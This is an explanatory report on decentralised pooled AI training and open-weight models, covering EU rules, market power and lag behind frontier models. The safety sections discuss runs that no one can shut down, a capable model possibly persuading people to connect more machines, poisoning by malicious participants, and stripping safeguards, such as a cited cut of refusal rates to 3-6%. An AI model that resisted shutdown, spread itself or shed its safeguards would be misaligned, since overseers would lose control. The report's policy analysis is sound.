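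According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, open-source developers don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk. To qualify, developers must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model, and they can't charge for it.

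Covenant-72B probably meets these conditions. Kimi K3 probably doesn't, because the guidelines exclude licences that require large businesses to make a separate agreement. BLOOM's list of prohibited uses might be acceptable, since the guidelines allow proportionate limits for safety reasons. A model with unextractable weights, which Pluralis hopes to build, would fail for two reasons, because nobody could download it and users would have to pay the network.

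Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a start-up or volunteer group with almost no turnover, the maximum fine would be €15 million, about twice what Pluralis had raised by March 2025. The Commission may never fine a small project nearly that much, but the possibility could make people reluctant to act as coordinator.

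### Stopping a run that many people share

The safety risk most specific to pooled training is that nobody may be able to stop it. Long (2024), who works at Pluralis and favours the approach, considers this its most significant long-term risk in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*. A few people can cut the power to a data centre, but a model split across a network keeps working as long as the remaining machines can hold all its parts. To stop it, enough participants would have to leave at about the same time. If they earn money from the model, they lose income by leaving, and newcomers have a reason to replace them. Long also considers the possibility that a sufficiently capable model might persuade people to connect more machines.

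Long suggests that, in an emergency, outsiders who judged a run dangerous could join it repeatedly and send bad updates until the model was ruined. This would be expensive and would work only if the network's checks were imperfect. A network that defends itself well against saboteurs is therefore also harder to stop, and governments might have to disrupt its communication lines instead.

Every pooled run so far has depended on at least one party that could interrupt it. Cloudflare could have interrupted Covenant-72B's run by turning off the nodes' shared storage, and Pluralis could have ended its own run by switching off its machines or refusing to renew participants' credentials.

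Stopping an operator may not stop the project, however. When Covenant AI left Bittensor, participants began reviving the company's subnets within days, and an order addressed only to the company would not have prevented that. The participants still needed machines and money, and the revived pretraining subnet started with a very small model. The episode is therefore better evidence that a community can restart a project than that it can continue a large run without its operator.

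Stopping a run also has no effect on weights that people have already downloaded. Barnett argues that no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy of a model, and even Kimi K3's weights fit on one large hard drive. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and a model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a small cluster. Barnett would therefore rather prevent the training of dangerous models than try to control their use.

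Kryś and colleagues are somewhat less worried about released weights, because running a strong model on a large scale still requires specialised chips, usually in data centres that a government can find. That requirement would help against misuse that needs thousands of copies, but much less against a model that can do serious damage with one or two. Barnett is particularly concerned about models that could automate AI research, since they might improve training methods without a large training run of their own.

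### Removing safeguards and corrupting the model

Someone who has the weights can retrain a model to ignore its safeguards. Long argues that unextractable weights would prevent this, since anyone who wanted to change the model would need the network's agreement. *Unextractable Protocol Models* measures this protection with a ratio:

excludability = computing needed to obtain a usable copy ÷ computing needed to train the model in the network

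The ratio compares the computing needed to steal the model with the computing needed to train it, so at a ratio of 1 the two are equal. The figure for stealing includes the attacker's work as a participant and any further training needed to repair the stolen copy. If this protection works, nobody could copy and retrain the model, but it would exist only on a network that may have no off switch.

Developers who want to publish their weights can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement. General programming skill probably accounts for much of the rest, and Moonshot couldn't remove that without making the model less useful. Someone with the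 right material and enough chips could also teach the model what Moonshot left out.

A pooled project could filter its training text in the same way, since the operator normally chooses it. But the operator has less control over what participants train on. Covenant-72B's participants could modify their software, and Gauntlet's checks didn't rule out training on other text in addition to the operator's.

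Participants could also corrupt a model deliberately. Discarding extreme updates helps, but Long cites attacks that still made models effectively useless. One method has a mathematical guarantee that holds if no more than about 9% of nodes are malicious. Covenant-72B, which relied on different defences, used updates from about 17 nodes per round, so two attackers would have exceeded that share. Long adds that such guarantees don't apply to models whose layers are split among machines, as Pluralis-8B's were.

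Repeating a participant's work is also an imperfect check, because two machines can get slightly different answers to the same calculation if they round numbers differently or add them in a different order. The checker therefore has to tolerate small differences. Long suggests making participants deposit money that they lose if a random check finds a clearly wrong result. That makes cheating for profit irrational, but a government or criminal group that wanted to plant a hidden behaviour might be willing to lose the deposit.

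### The case that pooled training is safe enough

Long nevertheless concludes that pooled training would make AI safer overall, mainly because people can inspect the process. Companies keep their data and training methods secret, so users can't tell whether a model has dangerous behaviour in some narrow area, deliberate or accidental. In a public run, outsiders can examine the model's design, its training text and later changes to it. They can also test the model before the run ends if the operator publishes intermediate copies.

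Long goes too far in claiming that this removes the risk of secretly corrupted models altogether. Public records help investigators find bad text or faulty code, but they can't show exactly what each participant's machine did, and nobody can read a model's behaviour from its weights. Inspection also helps only if someone does it. A company employs staff to test its models, while volunteers may prefer more interesting work.

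Controlling who can join a training run is a more direct safeguard. Avraham and colleagues want training to have no leader, but Agora's admission service decides which machines can join, and the operator can limit a run to particular types of chip. Regulators could ask operators to check participants' identities at admission. However, the service currently checks machines rather than their owners' intentions, and a project that screened people closely would no longer be permissionless.

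Long also expects developers to race each other less, because people would gain more by joining the largest network than by competing with it. This only works if pooled networks become larger than any company's. While the pooled networks are much smaller, the companies will keep racing one another, and the networks will compete among themselves for machines and investors.

A better reason for calm at present is that pooled models are well behind the frontier. Kryś and colleagues recommend judging them by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they make possible beyond what other tools already allow. Anyone planning to misuse a free model would choose the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro over Covenant-72B. If pooled models stay well behind, Kryś and colleagues think that defences against the abilities of stronger models could be ready before they gain the same abilities, and governments might not need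 to intervene.

This argument would weaken if companies stopped releasing strong open models, because pooled training might then become one of the main sources of models without a company's restrictions. But it would first have to produce models as capable as the open weights already in circulation.

### Whether pacing rules should cover pooled projects now

Several proposals in 2026 aim to slow frontier AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

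Such rules don't need to cover today's pooled pretraining. During a 90-day wait, Covenant AI's participants could have trained about one more model of Covenant-72B's size, using a thousandth of the computing used to train Grok 4. Compliance would also burden a small project much more than a leading company.

A halt lasting many years could give pooled projects time to catch up with the frontier. Scher and colleagues want development to stop until researchers can make superintelligence safe, which might take decades. If the frontier stopped advancing and pooled runs returned to their earlier growth of twentyfold a year, they would close a 10,000-fold gap in about three years. An agreement to halt for that long would therefore have to include pooled projects from the start, as theirs does.

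Post-training is a more immediate gap in the rules. A project can download a strong model instead of pretraining one, and reinforcement learning is well suited to scattered machines. Under the EU's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the changes take more than a third of the original training compute. For Kimi K3, that would be about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rough estimate above, nearly seven times what Covenant-72B took in total. A pooled project could therefore do far more training than any has done so far without taking on a provider's duties. INTELLECT-2 barely improved on the model it started from, so there is little evidence yet that outsiders' machines would make a strong model much more dangerous. But a pacing law could easily cover that possibility by applying to any model whose tested abilities pass a set level, regardless of who trained it or how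 little compute they added.

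## What open collaboration changes about who controls AI

Pooled training worries regulators because it could spread control over AI to people they can't easily find. Many supporters want control spread more widely because a few companies now make most of the important decisions about the technology. But one company makes the chips, another pays for the training run, and a third may run the finished model for customers, so opening up one of these stages can leave control of the others as concentrated as before.

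### From chips to purposes

Open weights and pooled training do little to change who makes the chips. Pooled runs can use chips outside large data centres, which slightly reduces the power of the companies that own those centres, but contributors still have to buy their chips, so far mostly from Nvidia.

Whoever runs a large training run decides what text the model learns from and which languages it handles well. People who download the weights have no part in those decisions. Pooled training could give contributors a say, but so far the operators have chosen the design and the data, and Pluralis has not yet carried out its plan for contributors to own a model. Covenant AI's founder also accused one man of controlling the payment network that its participants depended on. Volunteers had far more influence over BLOOM, which was trained on a single supercomputer, so supplying the chips and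 having a say in the model are largely separate.

No known pooled training run has come close to frontier scale, though Fair Observer's opinion piece *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) describes pooled training as a third competitor to the United States and China that trains frontier-scale models.

Open weights make the most difference to adapting models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission on China, reports that developers had published more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. They did not have to persuade Alibaba that their versions were worth making. People who want to remove a model's safeguards have the same freedom. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites an assessment in which the refusal rate of the newest model from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was cut from about 95%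 to between 3% and 6% at an estimated cost of $4,400.

The supplier of a closed model can raise its price, change how it behaves or cut a customer off. No supplier can do this to a copy of an open model that runs on the customer's own machines. But the largest open models need dozens of data-centre chips, so most users rent the machines from someone else. Mozilla found that the best model able to run on a single server scored ten points below the top score on a widely used index, and the best model able to run on a single chip scored 23 points below it.

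People who can adapt and run a model can also decide how to use it, including for purposes no company would fund. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. In East Africa, farmers diagnose diseased cassava leaves offline, using a model small enough to fit on a phone. AI Potluck's *AI built and owned by the public* describes a broader project to assemble a complete, easy-to-use AI product from open-source parts.

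In October 2026, Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center published *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, which maps nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards and draws on 36 interviews. They find that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist everywhere else and don't depend on matching the frontier.

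The Center advocates decentralisation, and CoinDesk's *Connor Spelliscy* lists the Center's executive director as a co-founder of the Blockchain Association, a cryptocurrency industry group. The finding about chips and training is more credible because it is inconvenient for the Center. The finding about the other layers is weaker evidence because the interviewees build or study such alternatives, and builders wrote the three case studies about their own work. A system can also work well but have very few users.

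### How openness can help the largest companies

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) doubt that openness by itself reduces the power of the largest companies. They accept that openness lets outsiders inspect, reuse and extend a model. But making and running AI at large scale also takes data, human labour, software frameworks and computing power, and a few companies control much of the supply of these.

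On their account, openness can strengthen those companies. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, two free frameworks for building AI models. Developers who learn these tools produce work that fits easily into the two companies' systems and become easier to hire. People who build on a free model usually need to rent computing power too, often from the same few firms. Widder, Whittaker and West add that companies use the good reputation of open-source software to argue for lighter regulation, even when what they release is much less open than Linux.

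*How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026) applies similar reasoning to today's cheap open models. It is part of a series published with the AI Now Institute, which West co-directs. If several developers offer about equally good models and customers can easily switch between them, the price of using a model falls towards the cost of the computing. The profits then go to chip makers and to whoever runs models most cheaply, currently Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Europe would still be dependent, but on computing suppliers instead of model developers.

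*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible markets, depending on whether models become interchangeable and whether building a competitive one stays expensive. The leading AI companies do very well in only one, while chip and computing suppliers do well in all four.

In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promises that Hugging Face's model-sharing site will accept models from every developer and won't require Nvidia's chips. In *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B*, Cirrone (2026) describes the deal as a bet that open-source AI will drive growth while Nvidia's biggest customers turn into competitors. Wider use of open models sells more chips, so Nvidia has good reason to keep the promise for now. If Nvidia broke it, developers would find it much easier to move their files to another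 site than to replace Nvidia's chips, although they would lose Hugging Face's audience of 18 million users.

### Lower prices and the freedom to leave

The main reply to the sceptics is that customers gain even if chip makers gain more. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur start from the Bertrand paradox, a standard result in economics. Firms that sell an identical product and compete on price undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit. They think AI models come unusually close to these conditions. At least three companies make models of similar quality, customers can compare them on public tests, and routing software makes it easy to switch. Cheaper models behind the frontier also make it hard for the leading companies to keep prices high together.

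For any particular task, an open model sets a limit on what a closed one can cost:

highest price of the closed model = cost of using the open model + value of the closed model's better result

If an open model can answer a company's support question for one cent, and a closed model's slightly better answer is worth half a cent more to the company, the closed model's developer can charge at most 1.5 cents. But if the open model can't review a certain contract correctly, and a correct review is worth $500, the open model barely limits what the developer can charge, though other closed models still might.

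Open weights also protect customers from the model's own developer. DeepSeek raised its prices for generated text between 2.3-fold and 4.6-fold in August 2026, which Mozilla records as the first such increase by an open developer. Unlike customers of a closed model, those who dislike the new price can run the same weights elsewhere if the licence allows it.

### Chinese models in American companies

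American companies' use of Chinese models is a good test of both arguments, because it is large enough to matter and the companies had to explain it to investigators. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China jointly reported that businesses from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because these were cheap, adaptable and competitive with leading American systems.

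IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises what three companies told the committees. Airbnb runs adapted Qwen models on servers in the United States. One model handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each costing at least $5,000 to run, so the total could be as little as $125,000. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a model from Moonshot.

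Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. They still have to pay for computing, so, as the sceptics would expect, the money that might have gone to a model developer goes to whoever supplies the servers. But Airbnb has more freedom than it would with a closed model, since making the model doesn't in itself let Alibaba switch off the copies Airbnb runs or read Airbnb customers' messages.

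The evidence on leaving a supplier is fairly encouraging. DoorDash said it could move most of its uses to other models almost immediately, though one model that was part of a larger system would take up to six months to replace. The chairmen compare Chinese AI to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to remove. DoorDash's answer suggests that replacing a model is usually much easier than replacing equipment on thousands of masts.

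Knowing which model to replace can be harder. Anysphere sold Composer 2 under its own name, and the public learned that it was built on a Chinese model only after an independent developer identified that model. Customers who don't know which models a product contains can't choose to avoid their suppliers, so the chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials" that lists them.

Open weights have also created some concentration of their own. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, and the best American open model ranked tenth in the comparison the committees used. Downloads are a crude measure of use, because software can fetch the same model many times. But Luong describes a loop in which wide adoption helps Chinese developers improve their models, which attracts more users. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank,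 argues that the spread of these models is displacing American open-source developers.

The companies' independence therefore covers only the versions they already have. The chairmen note that Chinese licences are getting stricter and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If that happened, Airbnb could keep its current Qwen models but would need a new source of better ones. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen want to ban Chinese models in federal contract work but also want an American open-weight initiative, so even these critics accept that companies will want models they can download.

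### When a few months' lag matters

An open model can limit prices for customer support even if it always stays a few months behind, because that work doesn't need the newest model. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, says in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that a cheaper model is good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. An investor quoted in the same article expects open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' queries, with the other 5% going to OpenAI or Anthropic.

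A lagging model can take over most of the everyday work and still leave the two leading companies with most of the revenue. If those companies handled only the hardest 5% of queries, and each of those queries cost 50 times as much as a routine one, the companies would still receive almost three-quarters of all spending.

Mozilla's comparisons roughly show where the lag is noticeable. The first two rows compare Kimi K3 with leading closed models, and the third compares DeepSeek V4-Pro with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers ran most of the tests on their own models.

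| Test | Open model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) | 88.3 | 88.8 |
| FrontierSWE (software engineering) | 81.2 | 86.6 |
| Finding several facts in a million tokens of text | 41 | 89 |

Kimi K3 also ranked first for building websites in a vote among developers. On expert professional work, it trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which means graders would prefer the closed model's work about 63% of the time. A small business may not care about that difference, but a law firm whose rivals use the better model probably would.

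Long tasks are harder for open models. Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months, and the length of task that closed models can complete half the time has been doubling every 5.5 months. At any moment, closed models can therefore handle tasks longer by a factor of:

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

By Mozilla's estimate, the advantage of closed models was then mainly in tasks that take a person 8 to 12 hours. That range moves up as both open and closed models improve, so an open model eventually handles any given task. But a company that wants to automate the longest projects first will keep needing a closed model.

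The lag matters most where people compete directly, as in cybersecurity. The chairmen cite an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anthropic therefore controlled who could use that ability for only a few months. That may be long enough to repair important software before attackers have a similar tool, but defenders limited to open models would be at a disadvantage during that time.

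In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, more cited computing costs (27%) and maintenance (24%) as problems with open models than cited poor performance (17%). Half of those surveyed used both open and closed models. Better software for running open models might therefore reduce dependence on the leading companies more than slightly higher test scores would, and volunteers can write it without a large computing cluster.

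Narayanan and Kapur expect the leading companies to respond to falling prices by selling products that are harder to replace than a model. Investors may put $4 trillion to $8 trillion into AI infrastructure, and at a profit margin of only 5%, earning back even the lower sum over five years would take $16 trillion in revenue a year. A company can earn more from an AI agent that works with every team in a business and learns how the business operates. Customers could still download an equally good model, but it would lack what the old agent had learned. To be able to switch, they would need to keep that knowledge in a form another agent can use.
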